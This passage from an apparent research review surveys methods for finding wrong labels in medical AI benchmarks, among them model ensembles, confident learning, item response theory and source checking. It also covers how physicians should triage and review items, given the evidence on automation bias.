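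*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on four datasets in which each label records whether a short text agrees with a source passage. Four models answered each example with four different prompts, without seeing the label. The team averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each answer, then took the answer with the highest average as the group's answer and that average as its confidence. In one example, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text read "She is the nominee in 2016". The dataset labelled the text as inconsistent with the passage. The models as a group judged it consistent, with a confidence of 0.98, and the experts agreed with them.

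The group disagreed with the label in 17.5% to 39.4% of the examples, depending on the dataset, while experts found label errors in 6.2% to 21.2%. These figures imply that about 28% to 62% of the disagreements were real errors. When the group disagreed with more than 95% confidence, over two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Larger groups of models and prompts also detected errors better than small ones.

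The experts were two of the paper's authors. They saw neither the labels nor the models' answers, which is a good safeguard, but they examined only cases where the models disagreed with the label. When the models agreed with a label, the team accepted it as correct. The team therefore could not count errors that the models shared with the labels, and the study cannot give a true recall.

In CT-RATE, Yamagishi and colleagues added a smaller version of GPT-5.4 and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 and took a majority vote, which raised the average F1 slightly, from 95.1% to 96.0%.

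Combining models helped more when an objection from any one of them was enough to flag a fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks by five models. In this label-visible audit, the models saw everything that determines a score, namely the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software settings. Experts had independently revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separate faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly (54%), and the five models together identified 20 (83%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

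The drawback was that the five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor complaints. Tu and colleagues could not calculate the precision, because a finding outside the experts' list may still be right. For example, all five models flagged that one reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, which the experts had not noted. The team spent less than an hour sorting through the findings that matched no expert revision and was left with five groups of strong possible faults.

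A large majority of models can reject a correct label, as all twelve did on some questions in the experiments by Nananukul and Kejriwal. Even when at least eight of the twelve chose the same alternative answer, the auditor upheld an objection in only 59 of 94 cases (63%). Models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, so their twelve votes are weaker evidence than twelve independent votes would be.

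### Statistical detection

Statistical methods look for faulty labels without asking a model for a written verdict. The best known is confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced for datasets that sort examples into fixed classes. A model estimates the probability of each class for each example, and the method looks for examples where a class other than the given label is unusually probable.

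How high a probability must be depends on the class. Let p(j; x) be the model's probability that example x belongs to class j. The threshold for class j is the average of this probability over the n examples that have the label j:

t(j) = (1/n) × Σ p(j; x)

An example x counts as a probable member of class j if its predicted probability for that class, p(j; x), is at least the class's threshold, t(j). If x meets the threshold for several classes, the method picks the one with the highest probability. It flags the example if this class differs from the label. Counting the examples for each pair of label and probable class also gives an estimate of how often one class is mistaken for another.

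Suppose a set of X-ray reports is labelled either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model's average probability of pneumonia is 0.70 for reports labelled "pneumonia", and its average probability of no pneumonia is 0.90 for reports labelled "no pneumonia". The method uses these averages as thresholds. If the model gives a 0.75 probability of pneumonia to a report labelled "no pneumonia", the method flags the report because 0.75 is above 0.70. If the model gives a 0.85 probability of no pneumonia to a report labelled "pneumonia", the method does not flag it because 0.85 is below 0.90. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have flagged only the second report. Separate thresholds account for the model generally being more confident about one class than the other.

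The model must not have trained on the example it is judging, or it may have memorised the wrong label. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that the original method used four-fold cross-validation for this reason. Researchers split the data into four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat this until every part has been predicted. The predicted probabilities need not be accurate, because the method depends on their order.

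*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to choose test examples for people to review. The method suits labels like those in CT-RATE, where "present" means the same thing in every report, but it fits MedQA poorly because option B is a different answer in every question. It is also less reliable at finding errors that follow a pattern. For example, a model trained on labels like those in ClinicalBench would learn to treat "history of diabetes" as diabetes that has ended, so the method would not flag those labels.

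A newer approach works for multiple-choice questions because it uses only records of which models got which items right. It comes from item response theory, a set of methods exam boards use to analyse test questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected such records for 114 models on seven general benchmarks. Strong models should match the label on a sound item more often than weak ones, so a label is suspect if they match it less often.

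They describe the probability that a model matches the label with this curve:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so P moves from c for weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1, where strong models' chance of matching the label approaches 1, and once with d = 0, where it falls towards 0. They flag the item if the d = 0 curve fits better.

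Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Because there were over 18,000 unflagged items, that 3% amounts to roughly 550 faults, so the flagged items would include only a little over half of all the faults.

GPT-5.4 produced the verdicts behind these figures by combining the judgements of several strong models, so the figures measure agreement between models more than accuracy. Much of the benefit also came from a simple signal, the number of the ten strongest models that missed an item. When the researchers ranked items by that number, precision in the top 200 was still 91.5%. Before the analysis, the team removed the 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so neither ranking covers them. Running the method on a medical benchmark would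 require item-by-item results from many models, but no new labels.

### Checking against retrieved sources

All these methods depend on what the models know or have learned from the data. A model can also check a label against outside sources. Software finds relevant passages, and the model judges whether they support the label. This works best when the right document is already known.

Each entry in CIViC, a public database on mutations in cancer, links a claim to a published paper. The claim might be that tumours with a certain mutation respond to a certain drug. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) split each paper into passages of 1,000 characters, ranked them by relevance to the claim and gave the top five to a small version of Llama 3.1 that they had trained for the task. The model classified the passages as supporting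 the claim, refuting it or not containing enough information.

The CIViC rule flagged a claim unless the model gave the expected label in all three runs. This rule is much more sensitive than the one in the MedCalc-Bench re-audit, which required objections in four runs out of five. Suppose the model gives the expected label for a sound claim 90% of the time, independently in each run. All three runs would then give that label 73% of the time, so the CIViC rule would wrongly flag 27% of such claims. The MedCalc-Bench rule would wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand.

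Reisle and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 90 flagged and unflagged claims, so their study is one of the few that allow an estimate of both measures.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 73 | 76 |
| Total | 7 | 83 | 90 |

Of the 14 flagged claims, four were wrong (29% precision), out of seven wrong claims in total (57% recall). With only seven wrong claims, the true recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. Still, flagged claims were about seven times as likely to be wrong as the others, so an editor would find errors much faster by checking them first.

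In a larger run, the pipeline flagged 278 of 1,431 claims. An expert annotator set aside 33 because the available text did not contain the evidence, which might be in a supplementary table or an image. Of the other 245, the annotator judged that 91 (37%) needed action or had already received it. Editors had already rejected 25 of these 91. Of the remaining 66, only 16 were ordinary human errors, such as naming the wrong cancer. Another 29 were too general or too specific, such as an entry for "breast cancer" where the paper described breast ductal carcinoma, and 17 needed a format that CIViC had introduced in 2023. The 37% precision would be much lower if only plainly false claims counted as faults.

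A non-medical study found fewer errors among records that had passed automated checks. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) used a model and a rule-based checker to compare chemical records with their source articles. People reviewed 49 randomly chosen records that both had accepted, and all 49 were correct. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%.

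Checking labels against sources can also go wrong. The search may return the wrong passage, though in CIViC it found suitable ones in 70 of the 75 cases that people checked. The document may also be outdated or contain a mistake. One paper in the CIViC collection gave a mutation as S80I in one place and S80N everywhere else. Gemini 2.5 worked out from the genetic code that S80N was correct, but a checker that trusted the S80I passage would have rejected a correct claim.

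### The missing measurement for medical benchmarks

No published study appears to report both the precision and the recall, as judged by physicians, of a current model at finding faulty labels in a medical question benchmark. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench saw only flagged items, and no clinician has reviewed the Claude Opus 5.5 flags on MedQA and the other exam sets. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, where recall is modest.

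In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) checked medical questions and answers they had collected or generated to train a model. One clinician reviewed 60 items. Two model judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented content). These numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to assume that newer models catch nearly all errors.

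*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* covers more errors, 127 in 200 reports. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 51% of them with a precision of 64%, while GPT-4o found 33% with a precision of 50%. Both models are well behind current ones, and finding an error in a report is a different task from finding a wrong exam label.

The 2024 relabelling of MedQA covered the whole test set, so researchers could test a current checker directly by running it on the same items and counting how many of the physicians' objections it finds. The physicians' own mistakes would make this count less accurate, so someone would have to recheck each item where the checker and the physicians disagreed.

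## Which items go to a physician, and who does what

Physicians rarely have time to check every item, so benchmark builders need a triage rule to decide which ones physicians read. Builders have used four such rules: physicians read only the items that models flag, only those on which models disagree, only those that models pass, or every item after models have screened them.

These rules lead to different mistakes, as the example from the previous section shows. A benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, and a checker flags 40 of the faulty items and 95 of the sound ones. Suppose physicians correctly judge every item they read, at 255 seconds each, the average pace in the 2024 relabelling of MedQA. Builders drop every item a physician finds faulty. If physicians read only the items the checker passed, builders also drop all the flagged ones. For the rule about splits, suppose three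 such checkers work independently, and builders drop an item if all three flag it and keep it if none does.

| What the physician reads | Items read | Hours | Faulty items left in | Sound items thrown out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | 135 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Items on which three models split | 281 | 20 | fewer than 1 | about 1 |
| Items that the model passed | 865 | 61 | 0 | 95 |
| Every item | 1,000 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

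Sending physicians only the items on which the three checkers disagree looks like the most efficient rule here, but only because these checkers make independent mistakes. Real models often miss the same fault, and when they all miss it, they agree and the item never reaches a physician.

### Physicians read the flagged items

In the MedCalc-Bench re-audit and the CT-RATE cleaning, physicians reviewed only the items that a model had flagged. They could overrule a false alarm, but they never saw the errors that the model didn't flag.

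This rule suits a published benchmark, where every sound item is worth keeping. It also takes little time, and a team can save more by starting with the largest disagreements, as the MedCalc-Bench team did. The drawback is that a small numerical error can matter more to a patient than a large one, for example when a single point decides whether the patient gets a drug.

### Physicians read what the models passed

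A team building a new benchmark can throw out doubtful items and generate more, as Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did on a large scale in *LiveClin*. They started from 2,150 case reports published in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into a set of three to six multiple-choice questions that follow one patient from arrival to later care. A second copy of o3 criticised the set and the first copy revised it, for up to ten rounds. This produced 2,092 sets.

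Another copy of o3, the judge, then checked each set in two ways. It first compared the questions and labels with the case report. It then had to disregard the report and decide whether a test-taker could work out the answers from the questions alone. The report could still influence that decision, so the second check would have been more convincing if a copy that had never received the report had done it. The judge passed 1,869 sets and rejected 223, and no physician read the rejected ones.

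The sets that passed went to 239 physicians, who applied the same two checks. One physician reviewed each set, a second inspected the review, and the first revised it until the two agreed. The physicians validated 1,822 sets and rejected 47 (2.5%). The team then selected 1,407 sets, with 6,605 questions, for the published benchmark.

The review took about 1,772 paid hours and cost about $42,000, or 57 minutes and $23 per set. The two physicians together spent about 12 minutes on each question. Finding each rejected set cost about $900, though the review also gave some assurance about the sets that stayed. The physicians earned $24 an hour. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost about $266,000.

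Wang and colleagues report that the two physicians disagreed on only 8.7% of the sets. But the counts behind this figure add up to 1,407, the size of the published benchmark, so they leave out the rejected sets, where disagreement was probably more common.

### Physician-written and model-written questions

Wang and colleagues also used 200 case reports to compare several ways of writing the questions. They called a question trivial if GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered it correctly. The hours are working time for physicians and running time for models.

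| Writer | Passed physician review | Trivial | Hours per 100 reports | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92.5% | 38.5% | 188.9 | $4,534 |
| o3 alone | 84.5% | 16.5% | 0.13 | $35 |
| o3 with critic | 93.0% | 5.5% | 0.45 | $222 |
| o3 with critic and judge | 89.5% | 5.5% | 0.55 | $244 |

With the critic's help, o3 matched the physicians on accuracy. The difference between 93.0% and 92.5% is one set out of 200. o3's questions were also much harder for the three models. Physicians examined 44 cases in which the questions were trivial when humans wrote them but not when o3 did. In 22 of them, one reason was that o3 had kept incomplete or noisy information from the case report. Information in real cases is often incomplete or noisy, but missing information was also the most common fault that physicians found in MedQA, so some of the extra difficulty may come from defects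 in the questions.

The costs in the table leave out physician review, which came to about $2,000 per 100 case reports in the main project. With review, the model-written sets cost about $2,200 per 100 reports. That is half of what physicians charged for writing alone, and physician-written sets would need review too. Most of the money now goes to checking. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the whole benchmark every six months and estimate that each update will cost $53,500, including $45,000 for quality checks.

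### Does the judge make physicians stricter?

The share of sets that passed fell from 93.0% to 89.5% when the team added the judge. Wang and colleagues call this a positive outcome, arguing that the judge's written audit helps physicians notice subtle flaws.

There is a simpler explanation. The drop is only seven sets out of 200, from 186 to 179. Physicians passed 98.4% of the sets the judge approved, which fits if the judge approved 182 sets and the physicians passed 179 of them. In that case, the judge rejected 18 sets and the physicians only 3.

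Without the judge, physicians had rejected 14 sets. If their standards stayed exactly the same, they would have rejected 11 of the judge's 18 rejected sets anyway. They would have passed the other 7, which account for the whole drop.

This reconstruction assumes that both percentages refer to the same 200 sets. The audit may have had an effect, but the lower pass rate isn't evidence of one. A fair test would be to give the same judge-approved sets to two groups of physicians and show the audit to only one group. If that group rejected more sets, someone would still have to check whether the extra rejections were right, because an audit can lead a reviewer to make a false objection.

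If the reconstruction is right, 7 of the judge's 18 rejections (39%) were sets that physicians considered sound. At that rate, the judge would have rejected about 87 sound sets in the main project. Each cost only a few dollars to generate, so the financial loss was small. The effect on the benchmark could be more serious if the judge tends to reject sound questions whose reasoning it can't follow, because the benchmark would then lose some of its hardest items. The benchmark may also favour the model that did the judging. In the published results, o3 ranked first of 26 models, answering every question correctly in 35.7% of the cases, but GPT-5 was so close (35.5%) that a slight advantage could have decided the order.

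### When physicians reject most of what models pass

LiveClin's physicians rejected few sets, but model screening may not always leave so little to reject. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of clinical dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable but serve different values. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want intensive care to continue, while several clinicians worry that the treatment has become disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and switching to comfort care.

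GPT-5.2 wrote the cases and revised them once after scoring them against checklists. It then tagged each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four values: the patient's autonomy and benefit, the avoidance of harm, and fairness. Of these cases, 287 passed all the automated checks.

The team had enough reviewer time for only 110 of the 287 cases that passed the automated checks, and physicians rejected 60 of them (55%). In some of the rejected cases, the answer depended on medical evidence, not values. In others, the dilemma disappeared once it was clear whether the patient could decide or who had authority to decide for the patient. Some scenarios were contrived. Physicians also rewrote part of 24 of the 50 cases they kept, changing a median of 42% of the words, and revised the value tags in 18. Fewer than a quarter of the 110 cases were accepted with the model's wording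 intact. If the 110 were typical, physicians would have rejected about 157 of the 287.

In LiveClin, o3 had to keep revising a set until its critic found no factual error. Chandak and colleagues allowed only one revision and treated the criticism as optional, because they had found that GPT-5.2 removed realistic detail when it had to satisfy every comment. LiveClin's physicians could check each question against a published case report, whereas Chandak and colleagues' physicians had to judge whether a dilemma was genuine, which they could not look up in a document.

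### Physicians read the items on which models split

Models can also write the labels and leave physicians only the cases where the models disagree. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) used this rule for 750 questions about real hospital records. It has 25 scenarios, each asking the same question about 30 patients.

In one scenario, the question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The test is the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The answer is "yes" if creatinine rises at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or reaches 1.5 times the baseline. If nobody measured it after the scan, the label is "lack of data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the label is "medically ambiguous", because creatinine no longer reflects how well the patient's own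 kidneys work.

Two clinicians reviewed every scenario and revised its rules before the labelling began. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then applied the rules to each patient's record and wrote a report with a verdict. Clinicians later reviewed a sample of 75 cases, three from each scenario.

| Verdicts of the three models | Cases | Who set the label | Label matched the clinician in the sample |
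|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 556 | The models | 46 of 46 |
| Two against one | 183 | The majority of the models | 18 of 24 |
| All different | 11 | Clinicians | Not applicable (5 cases) |

Clinicians therefore set only 11 of the 750 labels directly. In the sample, the models' majority label matched the clinician's verdict in 64 of 70 cases (91%). In the other six, the clinician agreed with the model in the minority.

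The weak point is the 183 cases with a two-to-one vote. If a quarter of their labels are wrong, as in the sample, about 46 are wrong, though the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 80. Clinicians could have found many of these errors by deciding all 194 contested cases, and they would still have reviewed only a quarter of the benchmark.

The perfect result for unanimous cases is less reassuring than it looks, because the clinicians read all three models' reports, including the verdicts, and did not search the patient's record themselves. If all three models had overlooked the same blood test, the clinician would have had no way to notice. Chatrath and colleagues call the review blinded because the clinicians didn't know which model had written which report, but acknowledge that it was not truly independent. The researchers chose this design so that models would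 do the searching and clinicians could concentrate on interpreting the evidence.

The same problem affects their comparison with human agreement. Two clinicians independently reviewed another sample of 25 cases and agreed on 80% of the verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

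Kappa was 0.69 between the two clinicians, which implies that they would have agreed on about 35% of the cases by chance. It was higher between the labels and each clinician, at 0.87 and 0.81. But both clinicians had read the reports the labels came from, which would make their verdicts more likely to match the labels.

Clinicians rated 73% of the reports in the larger sample as sound and tagged the errors in the rest. Misapplied criteria made up 38% of the tags in the larger sample and 53% in the smaller one, while missed evidence made up 24% in both. Models may well be better at finding evidence than at applying criteria to it. However, clinicians who read only the reports can spot a misapplied criterion directly but will usually notice missing evidence only if another report mentions it.

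The models' share of the work was cheap. When Chatrath and colleagues later tested AI systems on the benchmark, one case cost $1.51 with GPT-5.5, $0.95 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2.05 with Claude Opus 5, the successor to one of the labelling models. At those prices, three reports on every case would cost about $3,400 in total.

Running a single model several times would cost even less, but it reveals fewer of the difficult cases. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. Each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 14% to 21% of the cases, so a triage rule that looked for verdicts that changed between runs would have missed them.

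### Physicians read everything

A physician has to read every item to catch both the faults that models miss and the sound items that they reject. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, took this approach for a simple task. They had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 medical questions in ten ways each, to test whether wording affects a model's answer. Smaller language models removed 224 of the 2,000 versions because the meaning seemed to have changed. One clinician then reviewed the remaining 1,776 over three weeks, without seeing the verdicts of two model judges.

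The judges rejected 23 versions. The clinician reinstated eight of these, which LiveClin's rule would have discarded, and rejected the other 15. The final counts show that the clinician rejected none of the 1,753 versions the judges had accepted, so the clinician could have produced the same benchmark by reading only the 23.

That saving depends on how accurate the judges are. Comparing two wordings of a question is easier than deciding whether a medical answer is right, and a single clinician may have overlooked faults in a long, repetitive set. Nobody checked the 224 versions that the first filter removed.

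A team can also divide a full review by skill. For *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 324 simulated conversations in which an AI assistant helps a physician by searching a patient's record and questioning the patient. Eight trained annotators checked and corrected the expected searches and the scoring criteria for all 1,296 turns. The annotators and a board-certified physician rated whether each conversation was realistic and coherent. This reserves the physician's time for judging clinical plausibility, but the annotators must recognise when a value that matches the record is the wrong one for the question.

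### A division of labour

Models can do most of the extraction, arithmetic and rule lookup, provided they show the passage, calculation and rule they used. In the CliniCARE-Bench tests, the evidence the 16 systems cited supported 87% to 97% of the factual claims in their reports. Omissions were a bigger problem, as the reports covered only 60% to 84% of the findings a case required and cited 41% to 70% of the policy documents that governed it. Clinicians should therefore list the required findings and documents in advance, so that software or a trained annotator can check whether any are missing.

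A label can be wrong even when code does the arithmetic correctly. The hardest CliniCARE-Bench scenario, with an average accuracy of 37%, concerned CURB-65, a pneumonia score that adds one point for each of five yes-or-no criteria. Adding five points is easy, so the errors probably came from the inputs or from how the systems applied the rules.

Clinicians should write the criteria, several different models should apply them, and a physician should decide the cases where the models disagree. The criteria need to state when there is too little evidence to answer. In one CliniCARE-Bench case, a patient with cirrhosis had a brain disturbance caused by the failing liver, and the systems had to identify what had triggered it. An infection of the fluid in the abdomen was a leading possibility, but the record showed no test of the fluid, so the label was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems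 still gave a definite answer, with a stated confidence of 78% to 100%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, noted the gap in the investigation but answered "no" anyway.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered "yes" in that test, although they had helped to label the case. When labelling, they had the clinicians' full rules, which no system received in the test. Unless clinicians set this label directly, at least one of the two must have answered differently when labelling. A single case can't show how much the rules help, because a model's answer can also change from one run to the next.

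Physicians should decide whether an item is ambiguous. All 16 systems gave definite answers too often, in 21% to 55% of the cases labelled "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". A model's consistency doesn't help identify ambiguous items either. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, and neither option won more than 70% of the vote in 24 of the dilemmas. When they asked 12 models about each dilemma ten times, the models mostly repeated the same choice, and their answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians than on the others.

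One physician is not enough for this decision. When eight physicians tagged the values in these dilemmas again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags on average. They mostly disagreed about whether a value was at stake. A benchmark should record how physicians split on an item like this, because a single label would hide the disagreement.

Physicians should also make the final decision on each label and be able to restore items that a model has rejected. In LiveClin, physicians made the final decision on every set that entered the benchmark, but 223 of the 270 rejections were made by the judge alone. A physician review of 50 of those 223 sets, chosen at random, would have shown roughly how many sound sets the judge rejected. It would have cost about $1,100 at the project's rates, less than 3% of the review budget.

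## How physicians should review an item

A physician's agreement with a label is good evidence only if the physician could easily have disagreed. Physicians who see a model's answer before they form their own tend to follow it, even when it is wrong. The evidence therefore favours having two physicians answer each item separately, without seeing the label or any model output, and comparing the answers afterwards. A third physician settles any disagreements, and any of the three may answer that the item cannot be resolved.

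### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer may see only the case and the question, or also the reference label, a model's answer and the model's reasoning. The extra material can save time, but it can also anchor the reviewer's judgment. Researchers call over-reliance on a machine's answer automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured automation bias in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

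The physicians given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If these scores cover all six cases and the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, the loss on those three was about twice the overall difference.

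Experience only partly protects physicians from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found less automation bias among residents with more training, but only 20 residents took part.

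Twelve errors in 40 suggestions is not unusual for contested benchmark items, though it may be more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. In the MedCalc-Bench re-audit, 13 of the 50 new labels differed from the physician's answer.

Physicians should start reviewing an item without seeing the model's reasoning. Although they can check each step, wrong reasoning may mislead them and correct reasoning may help little. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct explanations did not raise it significantly above that of students who saw none. Physicians may be better than students at spotting a bad argument.

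Reviewers can't be relied on to notice when a model has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students gave their diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 and fell for 26. Ratings of the AI's influence were higher in both groups than among students whose accuracy stayed the same. Reviewers who say a model swayed them may therefore have become either more or less accurate.

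Feedback may not fix the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians, with an average of 13 years of experience, to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of the patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result of each decision immediately.

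The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% in the other group. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. Following the labels was reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. But their ratings still differed after they had seen 60 outcomes. Benchmark reviewers usually see no outcomes, so they have even less chance of discovering that a model's flags are unreliable.

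Sometimes the reviewer has to see the model's output, for example to check a long extraction from a patient's record. A warning can then help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

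The trial can't show which of the two warnings helped, and no group worked without recommendations. Such a warning also depends on the rating models, so if all three accept a wrong answer, the physician gets a green light for it.

### Answering first and comparing afterwards

A reviewer can answer first, then see the label and revise the answer, as the physicians could in the 2024 relabelling of MedQA.

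*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders by randomising 70 US physicians to see an analysis by a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers to written cases. Average scores were 75% before physicians saw any AI output, 82% for those who answered first and then revised, and 85% for those who saw the analysis first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

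GPT-4 scored 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors, so following it usually helped. That may be why this result seems to favour showing the model's answer first. The aim was to get the best diagnosis for the patient, whereas a physician in an audit has to find out whether the model or the label is right. An answer copied from either one doesn't help with that, even if it is correct.

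Recording the first answer also shows how the model changed physicians' answers. Among the physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. Without the first answers, nobody could have identified those 12. Answering first took modestly more time, at 688 seconds per case (723 excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure), compared with 631 for the others.

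A benchmark team should also blind the model, by collecting its answer in a separate session that contains no human answer. In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and GPT-4 was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 such cases, its analysis still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matching cases where the model had gone first. The sample was small and the team ran the comparison after the trial, but the gap is large.

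### Two studies that used GPT-4 differently

In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) let physicians see GPT-4's answers before writing their own. GPT-4 answered 14 questions about each of 56 notes from eight hospitals, giving 784 answers. Two physicians at each hospital wrote their own answers and recorded whether they agreed with GPT-4. They were not supposed to see each other's answers. Both agreed with GPT-4 on 622 answers (79%), one agreed on 82, and neither agreed on 80.

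The 79% is hard to interpret because some physicians may have accepted a plausible answer they would not have given themselves, and the study has no blind group to show how often this happened. The 80 answers that both physicians rejected are stronger evidence, because any tendency to agree with the model would have made them less likely to reject its answers.

In *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* (Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues, 2025), physicians and GPT-4 separately read reports on cancer patients and recorded other illnesses, such as diabetes. Five physicians read 50 reports each, and GPT-4 read all 250. A radiation oncologist with more than 30 years of experience then reviewed the reports, concentrating on the disagreements, and decided which answers were correct. Measured against those decisions, GPT-4 found 96.8% of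 the illnesses and the physicians found 88.8%, but the physicians' entries were correct slightly more often (97.7% against 96.8%).

This is the better design for correcting labels because it shows where a physician and a model differ before either can influence the other. Its weakness is the expert, who apparently knew which answer came from GPT-4. He had also refined the model's instructions on 50 other reports until its results were at least as accurate as his own, so GPT-4's reading may have been closer to his than to another expert's. A second expert who hadn't helped write the instructions and didn't know the source of each answer would have made the comparison fairer.

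A model can also influence the answer key it is later tested against. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a junior radiologist mark errors in real reports and used models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest others. A senior radiologist made the final decisions. DeepSeek-R1 later found 89% of the errors, the most of the eight models tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second with 85%.

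DeepSeek-R1 may have had an advantage because errors it had suggested could enter the answer key. On English reports with deliberately inserted errors, the two models scored 94% and 93%. The change of language could also explain the smaller gap, but the simplest precaution is to exclude models that helped write the answer key from the ranking.

### How many physicians for each item

One physician per item, as in the MedCalc-Bench re-audit, is too few, even for errors visible in the text. Zhou and colleagues gave radiologists a set of reports with 120 known errors. On average, senior radiologists found 78% of them and junior radiologists found 80%.

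A team with two physicians can measure how often the two agree, but the raw percentage can mislead. For example, the physicians might each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 88.

| | Second physician passes | Second physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First physician rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If they had passed and rejected items at random at these rates, both would have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would have rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the physicians achieved:

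κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

The low value reflects a real problem. An audit is meant to find faulty items, but the two physicians each rejected ten items and only four were the same.

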